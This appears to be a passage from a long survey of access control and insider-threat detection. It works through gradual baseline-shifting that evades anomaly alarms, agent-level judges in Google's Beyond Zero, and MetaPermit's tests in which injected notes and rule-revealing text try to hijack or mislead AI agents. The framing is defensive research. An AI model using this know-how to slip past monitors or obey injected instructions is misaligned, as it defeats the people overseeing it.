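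One remedy is to treat new accounts more strictly. Pandey and colleagues suggest waiting 21 days instead of seven before fully trusting a baseline, and requiring a step-up check at a lower score until then. New access keys would get stricter treatment for their first 14 days. They estimate that these changes, combined with an analysis of the order in which people use resources, would reduce the share of missed imitators from 16.1% to below 8%. They based the estimate on the 45 misses and haven't tested it. However, new employees would face extra checks in their first three weeks, when they are least likely to know whom to ask for help.

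*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes baselines for groups such as marketing, finance and research, alongside individual ones that usually cover the last 14 days. An organisation could use a group baseline for a new account, comparing a new accountant with the finance group until she has a history of her own. This wouldn't catch an intruder who behaves like an average accountant.

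### Doubling a baseline in 18 days

Suppose an employee normally opens 100 customer records a day. The system raises an alarm if he opens more than 1.5 times his usual number. Every evening it updates that number with a moving average, which gives the newest day a weight of 0.1:

```
new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's activity
```

If he opens 140 records on the first day, there is no alarm, and the baseline rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 140 = 104. He can then open 1.4 times as many as that. By repeating this, he raises the baseline by 4% a day:

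| Day | Records opened | Baseline that evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 104 |
| 2 | 146 | 108 |
| 10 | 199 | 148 |
| 18 | 273 | 203 |
| 59 | 1,362 | 1,012 |

The baseline doubles in 18 days and is ten times its original value after 59, without a single alarm.

The weight in this example is realistic. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) uses a weight of 0.08, and the same strategy would then double the baseline in 22 days. The paper's system measures unusual activity in standard deviations, so the actual speed would depend on how much the person's activity varies. The system also requires several kinds of evidence before it confirms a threat, which makes shifting one baseline less useful to an attacker.

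An accountant who gradually takes over a departing colleague's customers could produce exactly the same numbers as the dishonest employee, so a system that only counts records can't tell them apart. If the system never updated her baseline, it would raise an alarm about her every day for as long as she had the extra customers.

Microsoft lists such changes, including new administrators and changes of role, among the usual causes of false alarms in Sentinel. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulated a change in honest users' behaviour, of the kind a merger or a move to a new computer system might cause. The earlier the change came, and so the longer it lasted, the more false alarms the detection system produced.

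### Slower updates and excluded data

If the weight of the newest day were reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, the dishonest employee would need 174 days to double his baseline. But the baseline would also adjust to honest changes more slowly, by about the same factor. If an employee's work doubled overnight from 100 records to 200, she would trigger alarms for 41 days instead of four.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this trade-off mathematically. In their model, the baseline is the average of past events, and the system accepts any event within a fixed distance of it. An attacker who controls all the new data keeps adding events at the edge of the accepted range. To move the average by *D* times that distance, the attacker needs this many events:

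```
baseline of the last n events:          n × D
baseline of all events, starting at n:  at least n × (e^D − 1)
```

With *n* = 1,000 and *D* = 3, that is 3,000 events in the first case and about 19,000 in the second. Keeping every event makes the attack much harder because each new event counts for less, but the baseline also hardly changes when a user starts a new job. Sentinel uses periods of 7 to 180 days, depending on what it compares.

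Another option is to keep suspicious activity out of the baseline until someone has explained it. An intruder who suddenly copies 5,000 records then can't make that look normal by doing it repeatedly. This doesn't catch the employee who stays at 1.4 times his usual number, because nothing he does looks suspicious. The employee whose work doubled overnight would be worse off, because her baseline would stay at 100 and the alarms would continue until someone confirmed that her job had changed.

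### Fixed limits and comparison with colleagues

A fixed limit doesn't move with the baseline. If nobody may open more than 300 records a day, the dishonest employee reaches the limit on day 21. He can still open 299 a day after that, and an honest colleague who needs 400 at the end of the year has to ask for an exception.

Comparing people with their colleagues is a better defence against gradual shifts, because one person supplies only a small part of the data. Kloft and Laskov show that if an attacker controls a share *s* of the data and the honest data stay the same, the expected shift never exceeds

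```
s / (1 − s)
```

times the accepted distance, however long the attack lasts. For one of 20 people who contribute equally, the limit is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. If five of the 20 cooperate, it rises to 0.33. In an individual baseline the employee supplies all the data, so *s* is 1 and there is no limit. In experiments with real web traffic, the attacker needed to control between about 5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack.

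For shared baselines, Kloft and Laskov add another safeguard: the system can stop learning and return to an earlier baseline when false alarms rise. False alarms rise because an attacker who moves the average pushes some honest activity outside the accepted range. This safeguard doesn't work for an individual baseline that consists entirely of the attacker's own activity.

Sentinel already makes such comparisons. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* explains that Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers for each user by shared security groups, mailing lists and similar information, and gives small groups more weight. An analyst can search for sign-ins from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among their peers. People who can join mailing lists freely may be able to influence who Sentinel counts as their peers, much as Hana influenced the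 network's decision. Peer comparison also misses misconduct that the whole group shares, and it is of little use for someone whose job nobody else does.

### Rules in front of a learned score

An attacker who imitates a user perfectly can still do only what that user has permission to do, so strict rules limit the damage when a baseline fails. *ZT-DAC*, the system for energy networks, first checks whether the requester's role allows the action, whether the device is healthy and whether its certificate is valid. A homeowner with solar panels can't change voltage settings that only the grid operator may control, even if the request looks normal.

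The request also needs two trust scores of at least 85 out of 100, one from a fixed formula and one from a learned model. The model scores every further request in the session and ends access if the score drops below 85.

| Stage | Rightful requests refused | Wrongful requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and fixed formula | 14.4% | 0% |
| Learned model | 3.9% | 10.7% |

The two stages were tested against different labels, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole system. The model also can't correct the first stage's false refusals.

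The data are synthetic here too, and the model learned to reproduce a score from another formula without being shown that formula. The results cover all 5,248 records, including the 70% used for training, and show that the model can copy the formula fairly well. A different test would be needed to find out whether the formula recognises intruders, or withstands one who shifts a baseline over several weeks.

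The fixed formula for the first trust score has a problem of its own. Each signal again ranges from 0 to 1:

```
trust score = 100 × (1 − 0.3 × request rate
                       − 0.3 × recent refusals
                       − 0.2 × unusual hour
                       − 0.2 × poor network reputation)
```

Suppose an engineer has to repair a battery system at 03:00. If the hour counts as fully unusual and everything else is normal, her score is 80 and the access control system refuses her. That refusal raises the value for recent refusals, so her next score is lower. If that value rises above 0.5, the system will still refuse her in the morning, when the hour is normal.

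## Google's combination of fixed rules and learned checks for staff and AI agents

Google is developing a combination of fixed rules and learned checks for its staff and the AI agents that work for them. Valente and Zalewski described the design in *Beyond Zero* (May 2026), when both worked on security at Google. The fixed rules are meant to guarantee a minimum of protection, and the learned checks are meant to add further caution.

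### From whole applications to single documents

Beyond Zero extends an earlier Google model called BeyondCorp. Many companies put their internal applications behind a firewall and trust anyone inside it, so an intruder who gets past the firewall can reach a lot. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward (2014) announced that Google was giving up this privileged internal network and moving its applications to the internet. A follow-up article, *BeyondCorp* (2016), describes gateways that let people reach a resource only if they have a minimum level of trust, which depends partly on an inventory of devices.

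| | BeyondCorp | Beyond Zero |
|---|---|---|
| A decision covers | one application | one operation on one resource |
| Information used | identity and device | also behaviour, the data and current work |
| Period considered | the request alone | activity before and after it |
| Investigation | afterwards | within minutes, and can change access |

Valente and Zalewski's main reason for the change is the growth of AI agents, which request far more data than people do and often have all their user's permissions. A salesperson with access to 50,000 documents will never read most of them, but an agent could read them all in a day.

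### How the system reaches a decision

To control access to individual documents, the system needs data on what each requester is working on and how sensitive each document is. A model can't work this out while someone waits for a file to open, so AI prepares these attributes in advance from personnel records, project databases, the documents themselves and past use. In one of Valente and Zalewski's examples, AI determines from work records that an employee's current assignment requires data about only customers A, B and C.

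When a request arrives, a fast path evaluates ABAC rules over these stored attributes, such as a rule that could stop a customer support worker from opening a VIP's data. A slower path looks for unusual patterns across many events, such as someone opening 500% more files than their colleagues. It can't prevent the first of those accesses, but it can intervene afterwards. The results also become attributes that the system can use in later decisions, even in other applications.

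An example about a system administrator shows how the two paths work together. She signs in as usual, but in another window she looks up answers to basic questions that any experienced employee would know. The system stores this as an attribute indicating risk. When she attempts a rapid series of risky operations, the fast path finds that attribute and asks her to touch her security key. An honest administrator who had just taken over an unfamiliar system might look equally suspicious, but touching a key takes only a few seconds.

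The system can allow a request, deny it or issue a challenge, which is Google's word for a step-up check. A challenge can require a key touch, a written reason, a selfie or a manager's approval. Containment lasts longer and removes some or all of a requester's access. Passing a check lifts some containments, while others last until the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the person and their manager.

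Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make the vast majority of containment decisions by itself. It would pass only a tiny share to human reviewers, when there is high confidence in malicious intent. So nobody would review the doubtful cases before containment, although these probably include most of the people the system contains by mistake.

### SalesGenie asks for a strategy document

SalesGenie is a hypothetical AI agent whose user works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast. If the agent requests a highly sensitive strategy document in Google Drive, BeyondCorp grants access because the agent and its user both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports.

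Beyond Zero has more information. The document is rated Highly Confidential, the top level, because someone could use it for insider trading. Normally only the strategy and finance teams read it. The user's risk score is also raised, because he has recently tried to open other things unrelated to his work. A rule requires a valid work assignment for such documents. In the notation used earlier, it is roughly:

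```
confidential rule:  require step-up checks if
                        resource.sensitivity = highly_confidential
                        and resource.subject not in requester.work_assignment
```

The user has to confirm that he wanted the agent to open the document, and then the team that owns it has to approve. His confirmation guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. If the user himself plans to sell the document, he will confirm, but the owners can still refuse. In the example, he fails the checks. Meanwhile, the slower path has examined more of his recent activity, which might include attempts to copy data out of the company, and the system contains him.

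If the project database were out of date, like the hospital's copy of its personnel data, a user who joined the strategy team on Monday would face the same two checks. A colleague on the team could then approve the request. If someone is available to do so, this is better than the outright refusal that the engineer in the *ZT-DAC* example would get at 03:00.

People who use agents will face needless checks more often. Suppose the system wrongly challenges one request in 1,000. Someone who opens 100 documents a day would face a needless check about every two weeks, but an agent that makes 10,000 requests a day would cause ten a day. At that rate, the fatigue that Microsoft warns about could make the user's confirmation useless against a hijacked agent.

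### What the fixed rules guarantee

Valente and Zalewski call the fixed rules the "floor" and the learned part the "ceiling". If the learned part can only raise objections, the system works like this:

```
allowed = fixed rules permit
          and learned check doesn't object
```

The system then allows only what the fixed rules permit, however bad the learned model is. Google Cloud's advice on unused permissions has the same kind of guarantee, because it can almost never widen access.

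However, Valente and Zalewski also expect that a mature system could drop checks. A security key touch might be unnecessary if the same person turns up at the same hour in the same place, and the system could demand it again if the behaviour changed. The formula would then be:

```
allowed = fixed rules permit
          and (requester touches key
               or learned check rates the risk as low)
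```

Suppose malware on an accountant's laptop starts requesting files at ten in the morning while she is at her desk. The person, time and place all look normal, so the system doesn't ask her to touch her security key. A fixed requirement would have stopped the malware, because it can't physically touch a key. When the system can waive that requirement, the guarantee covers only the first line of the formula, and the accountant's protection against malware depends on the learned model.

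A company could still waive the key for ordinary files to spare people needless checks, but always require it for a short list of dangerous operations, such as exporting all customer data.

Permissions may also grow. Valente and Zalewski describe an "access bubble" that grows or shrinks with what the requester needs at the moment. They don't specify whether it has a fixed outer limit, and the guarantee depends on having one. Suppose the fixed rules let a support worker see at most 500 customers' data, and the system opens three of those customers' data for today's work. If it opens the wrong three, she can see data she doesn't need, but she still can't see the strategy document. Without an outer limit, the system could open anything the rules don't prohibit, so the guarantee would cover only the prohibitions.

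Even with a limit, the fixed rules would let her see any three of the 500 customers, so the learned part determines which three.

### Fixed rules that test inferred values

Both the fixed rules and the learned checks use attributes prepared by AI, so a model's mistake can widen access even if the learned checks can only make access stricter. Suppose a fixed rule lets support staff read the data of customers they are assigned to. An employee reads a project note containing "ask Bea about customer D's old contract", and the model wrongly records him as assigned to customer D because of it. He can now read D's files, even though the rule is correct and the engine applies it correctly.

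The confidential rule has the same weakness. If a company has 10,000 documents that should be Highly Confidential and the model rates 1% of them too low, the rule doesn't protect those 100 documents until somebody corrects the labels. As with the hospital's sealed records, a proof that the rule works wouldn't cover the mislabelled documents.

Requesters may also be able to influence the inferred values, as Hana influenced the neural network's decision by editing her record. An employee who can edit project records could add himself to a customer's project. Google also lists past use of data as a source for what people work on, so someone who gradually opens more files may shift this attribute, as he could shift a behaviour baseline.

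Google has been more careful when AI changes the rules themselves. Google (2023) described SpeakACL, a tool that uses AI to draft changes to access rules. A teammate has to confirm the intent of each change, an automated system assesses its risk, and security engineers review any change not rated low-risk. Changing an attribute can give access to as many documents as changing a rule, so there is a good case for reviewing attribute changes as strictly.

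To limit the danger, the model could raise a document's sensitivity by itself but need the owner's consent to lower it. It could also propose work assignments for a manager to confirm, and documents without a label could count as Highly Confidential. These measures would cause more needless checks, but they would stop the model from widening access through these attributes without a person's agreement.

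The paper reports no error rates for the attributes or the decisions, so it is hard to judge how much of this matters in practice. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's July 2026 announcement, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) claim that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved detection of access abuse, but they give no figures. According to InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google hasn't built all the components.

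At Google's scale, even a tiny error rate would affect many people. Valente and Zalewski mention thousands of decisions a second in one passage and tens of millions of agent actions a second in another. One mistake in a million would mean 432 wrong decisions a day at 5,000 decisions a second, and 864,000 a day at ten million a second.

### Judging each action of an agent

Google offers its customers a preview of a learned check for AI agents' tool calls. A tool call is an agent's request to run an operation, such as sending an email. A language model judges whether each call fits what the user asked for and obeys company rules written in plain language (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

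Google's example is a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. One rule restricts unreleased results to company addresses, so the agent can email them to the company's controller but not to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

Google warns that the verdicts may vary, and recommends testing the product before enforcing them and using it alongside other controls. InfoQ reports that one commenter in an online discussion of Beyond Zero called "non-deterministic access controls" a terrible idea. The objection is less serious for a judge that can only block calls, because the agent's permissions still limit what the agent can do. But a company can't rely on such a judge to block the same bad call every time.

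In *Agentic-ZTA*, language models make the access decisions themselves. Any of the three core agents can refuse a request alone, but none can grant one alone. In a testbed, 95.0% of the system's decisions were correct.

### Fixed rules over a language model's answers

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a language model describe each tool call and leave the decision to fixed ABAC rules. In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking through her transactions, the agent finds a note from Eve, an attacker, that imitates Alice and asks for the money to go to Eve. The model has to infer five attributes for each possible transfer:

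| Attribute | Transfer to Eve | Transfer to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | yes | yes |
| Is the goal clear? | clear | clear |
| How risky is the call? | high | high |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | directly | directly |
| Do the details fit the request? | no | yes |
| Decision by the fixed rules | refuse | grant |

The system sends the agent the reason for the refusal, and the agent can then pay Bob instead. The first two attributes depend only on Alice's request, so Eve's note can't affect them, but they are the same for both transfers. Only the fifth attribute protects Alice's money, and no fixed rule can check whether the model got it right. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their guarantee as "architectural rather than semantic".

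They tested the system on 7,545 simulated attacks in seven groups of tasks. These are some of the results with Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without → with MetaPermit | Tasks completed under attack, without → with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 11.3% → 0% | 65.2% → 77.1% |
| Banking | 36.4% → 0% | 70.6% → 65.0% |
| Shopping | 27.7% → 0% | 45.1% → 9.3% |
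| Daily life | 47.1% → 0% | 61.0% → 14.8% |
| Software projects | 28.8% → 0% | 69.1% → 19.2% |
| All seven groups | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |

The protection is excellent, but the last three groups of tasks show its drawback. These tasks are more open-ended and include instructions from other people that the agent may need to follow. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in her inbox, the account number is on the bill, not in her request. MetaPermit probably refuses many such calls because the details don't seem to fit what the user asked for. The overall figure of 50.1% doesn't show this because simpler office tasks make up a large share of the cases.

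In a harder test with another model, MiniMax-M2.7, Ma and colleagues fed 95 malicious calls directly to the system, with text that revealed the rules and told the model which answers to give. The text changed the risk attribute to a harmless value in 16.8% of cases, but the rules still blocked all 95 calls. With a sample this small, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as about 3%.

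To test whether fixed rules make the decisions consistent, the researchers also submitted 50 requests 20 times each. The model gave the same five answers every time for only 6% of the requests. The rules reduced the effect of this variation, and the final decision was the same every time for 42% of requests, compared with 32% when the model decided directly. If a bad request had a 10% chance of approval on each attempt, an agent that tried seven times would have about an even chance of getting it approved at least once.

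Beyond Zero would avoid some of this variation because it stores its attributes. A stored value stays the same until the next update, but if it is wrong, the system repeats the mistake for every request until then.

### Rules learned from recorded runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) infers the rules in advance instead of the attributes. It records an agent during harmless use and derives rules for each tool, including the permitted inputs, hours and order of operations. One research agent may read files only after listing the files in the folder, and only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in its recordings.

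Abaev and colleagues tested a research assistant and an IT support assistant. For each, the system learned from 60 harmless runs, then checked 40 new harmless runs and 10 violations. Across both assistants, it caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly refused 8 of the 80 harmless runs. Another six harmless runs failed because the agent's own model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. The researchers reasonably count these separately, but users would have seen 14 of 80 legitimate requests fail.

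Some of the violations were easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs. The harmless examples included a Gmail address, so the learned rules might well accept a thief who used a normal Gmail address.

With only ten recordings, the system produced rules that accepted almost any input. Sixty gave stricter ones, but even a published example is far too broad. This pattern is supposed to limit the research agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI:

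```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and `[^\s]*` matches any text without spaces. The third alternative doesn't name a folder, so the rule also accepts `./Payroll/salaries.txt`. A language model wrote the final patterns from drafts, but a reviewer can find this mistake by reading the rule.

Like D'Antoni and colleagues' tool, the method assumes that the recordings contain no misuse. Excluding rare inputs would be safer but would also block rare legitimate tasks.

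*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids inference by labelling each agent, tool and database with attributes in advance. None of the attacks in its benchmarks succeeded. However, a payment tool has the same label whoever receives the money, so such a system may have to ask the user or trace where the account number came from.

### Information that may guide a decision but not authorise it

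The agent should use the account number in the inbox bill but ignore the one in Eve's note, even though the user mentioned neither. In their November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang explain the difference in terms of authority. Suppose a user lets an agent send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, so the agent may send her the report. The agent then reads a document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The directory only identifies the recipient whom the user has already authorised. Copying in Bob would require a new permission, which the document has no authority to give.

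Under this principle, the agent could pay the bill if the supplier's account number matched a trusted record, because the user has authorised the payment. Eve's note would fail because Alice never authorised a payment to Eve. Someone still has to keep the trusted records correct and decide which source to rely on for each question.

Zhou and Zhang also warn that restricting the form of an answer doesn't give authority to its source. A workflow might accept only "yes" or "no" on whether a draft is approved for release. A "yes" can send confidential data out of the company, so it has to come from someone entitled to approve the release. Similarly, MetaPermit's five attributes restrict what the model can answer but don't make the answers right.

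In the SalesGenie example, approval by the document's owners meets this standard. An inferred work assignment meets it only if someone entitled to assign the work did so. If the model inferred the assignment from the files a person usually opens, the permission is based only on evidence about his habits.

Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes giving agents fewer abilities so that there is less to judge. Zhou and Zhang apply a similar idea to planning. If an agent can write a good report by processing approved records locally, it shouldn't get permission to send a larger set of records to an outside service, even if its chosen plan requires it.

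A system that judges each action separately can also fail to enforce a limit on the whole task. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the job to two others, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the single permitted purchase for one agent before either of them orders. If the order times out, the system has to keep that reservation until it confirms whether the purchase went through.

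## Why some groups of users are wrongly refused more often

The error rates reported so far are averages over all requesters. A false refusal rate of 1% could mean that a system refuses everyone once in 100 rightful requests, or that it always refuses one person in 100 and never refuses anyone else. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* looked for such patterns in 16 datasets and found that systematic errors were very common, although most research reports only averages. The study focused on intruders whom a system never catches, but a system can also repeatedly refuse the same honest users.

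### Equal refusals and equal false refusals

Whether access control is fair depends mainly on each group's false refusal rate, the share of its rightful requests that the system refuses or interrupts. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) uses the same kind of measure for products that check people's identity online.

A different measure compares how often the system refuses each group overall, whether rightly or wrongly. Researchers call equality on this measure demographic parity. Equalized odds, by contrast, requires equal rates of both kinds of error, as *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020) explains. The two measures conflict when one group makes more requests that the system ought to refuse. Suppose many contractors still try to open files from projects they have left:

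| | Employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful requests, all refused | 100 | 300 |
| Rightful requests refused | 45 of 900 (5%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| All refusals | 145 (14.5%) | 335 (33.5%) |

The system wrongly refuses contractors and employees at the same rate, but its overall refusal rate is more than twice as high for contractors. To lower the contractors' overall refusal rate to 14.5%, it would have to grant at least 155 requests that it should refuse. It could instead refuse employees more often, but it would then refuse 26% of the employee requests that it should grant.

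Equal error rates don't make alarms equally reliable for every group. Suppose office staff and remote staff each sign in 100,000 times, with 10 attacks on the first group and 100 on the second. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest sign-ins produces about 1,000 false alarms in each group. Only 0.9% of the alarms about office staff are true, compared with 8.3% for remote staff. To make the alarms equally reliable, the detector would have to cut the false alarm rate for office staff to about 0.1%, which would make the error rates unequal. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) connects this conflict to a known mathematical result: when groups differ in how common the problem is, an imperfect system can't have equal error rates across groups and also produce scores that mean the same thing for each group.

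### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a system scores how far each sign-in deviates from normal and flags anything above 50. Honest staff score 20 on average if they work regular hours and 35 if their hours are irregular. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

```
regular hours:    (50 − 20) / 10 = 3.0 standard deviations → 0.13% flagged
irregular hours:  (50 − 35) / 10 = 1.5 standard deviations → 6.7% flagged
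```

With one sign-in on each of 220 working days, someone with irregular hours gets about 15 false alarms a year, while a colleague with regular hours gets about one every three years. The system applies the same rule to both, and the two groups' average scores differ by only 15 points. But few scores in either group are near the threshold, so a small shift in the average can multiply the number that cross it.

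*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* proves a similar result for systems that flag people who match enough suspicious attributes. For example, honest people in one group might match one such attribute on average, and those in another group two. If the matches follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, a system that flags anyone with five or more matches would flag about 0.4% of the honest people in the first group and 5.3% in the second.

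Raising the threshold for everyone helps both groups, but whether it makes the system fairer depends on the measure:

| Threshold | Regular hours | Irregular hours | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 6.5 points | 49 |
| 55 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 2.3 points | 98 |
| 60 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 points | 196 |

The choice of fairness measure can also change how systems rank on real data. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared eight systems that recognise people by how they type. On desktop keyboards, the most accurate system was the fairest of the eight on a measure based on differences between groups and the least fair on one based on ratios. The difference is usually more informative for the people affected, because it shows how many extra refusals they get.

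### Irregular work and rare jobs

A personal baseline can adapt to a nurse who works every night, because her hours are regular. It is much less useful for a carer who works whenever a sick relative is asleep, because her hours are irregular.

Travel can also raise several signals at once. In the formula by Pandey and colleagues, an unfamiliar country, an unusual hour and a network address with a poor reputation can together add 44 points, so a moderately high anomaly score is enough to trigger the step-up check at 50. If the traveller is also using a borrowed, unregistered laptop, her total can reach 58 before the anomaly score is added.

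People who use assistive technology may have more than one normal pattern. Someone who dictates on days when her hands hurt and types on other days could look like two people to a system that checks typing. *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (2022) describes similar problems with physical checks, some of which require people to hold still or don't allow for a wheelchair user's height. It also warns that treating disability as a single diagnosis leaves out people with several impairments.

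Another cause is a lack of data on some users. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) found that, on a small website, requests for extra proof became rarer as a user's sign-in history grew. Similarly, Wiefling and colleagues found that infrequent users at Telenor faced more checks than daily ones. Someone who works one day a week may therefore face more checks per sign-in than a full-time colleague.

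Rare jobs are a harder case, because even a full-time specialist may have no colleagues to learn from. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe a model that tries to avoid penalising such people. Google has used it since 2018 to find staff who misuse their access. One part of the model represents an employee, mainly by the people they work with, and another represents a file by who has opened it before. The model learns to tell real pairs of employee and file from random ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, it ranks events by a quantity called lift, where a low value is suspicious. In simplified form:

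```
lift = share of all events in which this job opens this file
       / (share of events by this job × share of events on this file)
```

Suppose a log of 100,000 events contains 200 on a company's sanctions files. The company's only sanctions lawyer accounts for 100 events, 80 of them on these files, so the lift between her job and the files is 0.0008 / (0.001 × 0.002) = 400. Software engineers account for 50,000 events, 20 of them on these files, so their lift is 0.2. The model therefore flags the engineers and not the lawyer, even though her job is rare. However, the proof assumes unlimited data. If the lawyer started last week, the log contains very little evidence that sanctions lawyers use these files.

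### Old approvals and hidden stand-ins

A model that learns from past approvals can also learn the biases of the managers who gave them. Nobi and colleagues acknowledge that existing permissions leave out many people who should have access. These omissions would affect all groups alike if managers withheld access at random, but managers may have trusted some groups less.

Suppose 100 full-time and 100 part-time employees all need a customer database, and managers approved 95 of the first group and 70 of the second. A model that reproduces these decisions perfectly has a false refusal rate of zero for both groups when measured against them, but the true rates are 5% and 30%. The overall refusal rate is a better measure here because it shows the gap without relying on the managers' judgement of who deserved access. This works only because both groups need the database equally.

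Removing gender or age from the data doesn't solve the problem if other attributes reveal them. For example, *Facade* uses how long a person has been employed, which is likely to be related to age. Behaviour can reveal such traits too. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, tested 11 models that recognise people by their voice, typing, eye movements or walk. A simple classifier could guess a person's gender from the numbers these models produce to identify them. It was right 86% to 95% of the time for voice and 61% to 69% for typing. The typing result is weaker than it looks, because always guessing "man" would be right 61% of the time in one of the datasets.

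Khan and colleagues also tried to remove this information. For one voice model, accuracy at guessing gender fell from 86.1% to 52.1%, and the model recognised people almost as well as before. They measured recognition by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. Removal was less reliable for typing. One method raised the equal error rate of a phone-typing model from 12% to 45%. Another raised it only to 13% and hid gender slightly better, but it made gender easier to guess on a different typing model. These results show that the models hold information that would let them treat women and men differently, not that they refuse either group more often.

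### Refusals that cause more refusals

A small initial disadvantage can become permanent if the system learns only from access it has allowed. Suppose two carers start working in the evenings, and their first evening sign-ins score 48 and 52. The system lets the first carer in and adds the evening to her baseline, so her next one scores lower. It refuses the second carer and learns nothing about her new hours, so she scores 52 again the next day.

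The same can happen to permissions. If a risk check keeps an employee out of a database for 90 days, a tool like Google's recommender may suggest removing the permission because it wasn't used. If the permission is removed, the employee will still lack access after the risk check stops blocking them.

People who return after a long absence also have little recent evidence of normal use. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) found that errors in recognising people by their typing rose steadily over eight weeks as the stored sample aged. Someone back from several months of parental leave might fail such a check only because the system's record of her typing is out of date.

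### What researchers have measured

The most direct figures on the causes of false alarms come from Pandey and colleagues' synthetic data. Travel caused about 38% of them, automated software processes 31%, and administrators working after hours 21%. But these are shares of the alarms, so they don't show how often the system flags a traveller. The overall false alarm rate was 6.7%, so if travellers made 5% of the honest requests, the system would have wrongly flagged about half of theirs, or about 13% if they made 20% of the requests. The mix of causes also depends on how much travel and night work the researchers put into the data.

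Stragapede and colleagues tested 15,000 people on desktop keyboards, divided into 12 groups by age and gender, using one threshold for everyone. The best system was right 96.8% of the time for men aged 18 to 26 and 94.4% for women aged 45 to 79, so its error rate was about 1.7 times as high for the older women. Across desktops and phones, it was less accurate for women than for men in 11 of 12 age comparisons. Age had no consistent effect, and on phones the system was most accurate for the oldest men.

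These figures combine wrongly rejected users with wrongly accepted impostors, so they aren't false refusal rates. The participants were volunteers, mostly in the US, who each copied sentences in a single session of an online typing test. The researchers consider the differences small compared with those in face recognition, though not negligible.

Kantchelian and colleagues write that Google checks whether "certain categories of employees" are over-represented among the people flagged by *Facade*, its insider-threat detection system. They don't name the categories or give any figures. The check compares overall flag rates, which is reasonable here because real attackers are so rare that nearly everyone flagged is innocent. Flags also lead to an analyst's investigation rather than an automatic refusal.

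None of these studies measures how often an employer's system wrongly refuses access to people of different ages, genders or disabilities. The typing results and the threshold example make it likely that the rates differ between groups, but how much they differ in real workplaces is unknown.

### Separate thresholds and better information

An organisation could give staff with irregular hours their own threshold. At 65, the system would wrongly flag 0.13% of their sign-ins, the same as for everyone else. The drawback is that it would also miss more attacks on their accounts. If attacks score 70 on average, again with a standard deviation of 10, the result is:

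| Threshold for irregular hours | Honest sign-ins flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 65 | 0.13% | 31% |

An attacker who knew this would look for the password of someone with irregular hours. Lowering the regular staff's threshold to 35 would also equalise the false refusal rates, but only by raising their rate to 6.7%.

Separate thresholds can also make a test misleading. If a company evaluates each group at its own best threshold, the system looks equally good for both groups, even if the live version uses a threshold of 50 for everyone. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020) warns about this mistake.

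Some systems could set a threshold for each person. In the typing competition, this cut the best system's equal error rate on desktops from 3.33% to 0.77%. But the researchers chose each person's threshold using the same 30 scores they tested it on, 20 of which came from known impostors. In live use, attempts aren't labelled as genuine or impostor, and an impostor already in the account could influence the threshold.

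Giving the system better information about legitimate work is usually preferable to loosening the threshold. If the rota shows the system that a nurse is on duty tonight, it can stop treating the hour as suspicious and still consider other signals. The hour would still count against a thief who signs in as her when she is off duty, although a thief who has read the rota could wait for one of her shifts.

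Pandey and colleagues propose travel notices, separate scoring for automated processes and approved maintenance periods. In their synthetic data, these measures reduced false alarms from 6.7% to 4.1%. Travel, automated processes and maintenance caused about 90% of the false alarms, so the measures removed fewer than half of those they targeted. Attackers could also exploit the measures. For example, employees file their own travel notices, so a thief could file one before signing in from abroad, unless filing requires a step-up check.

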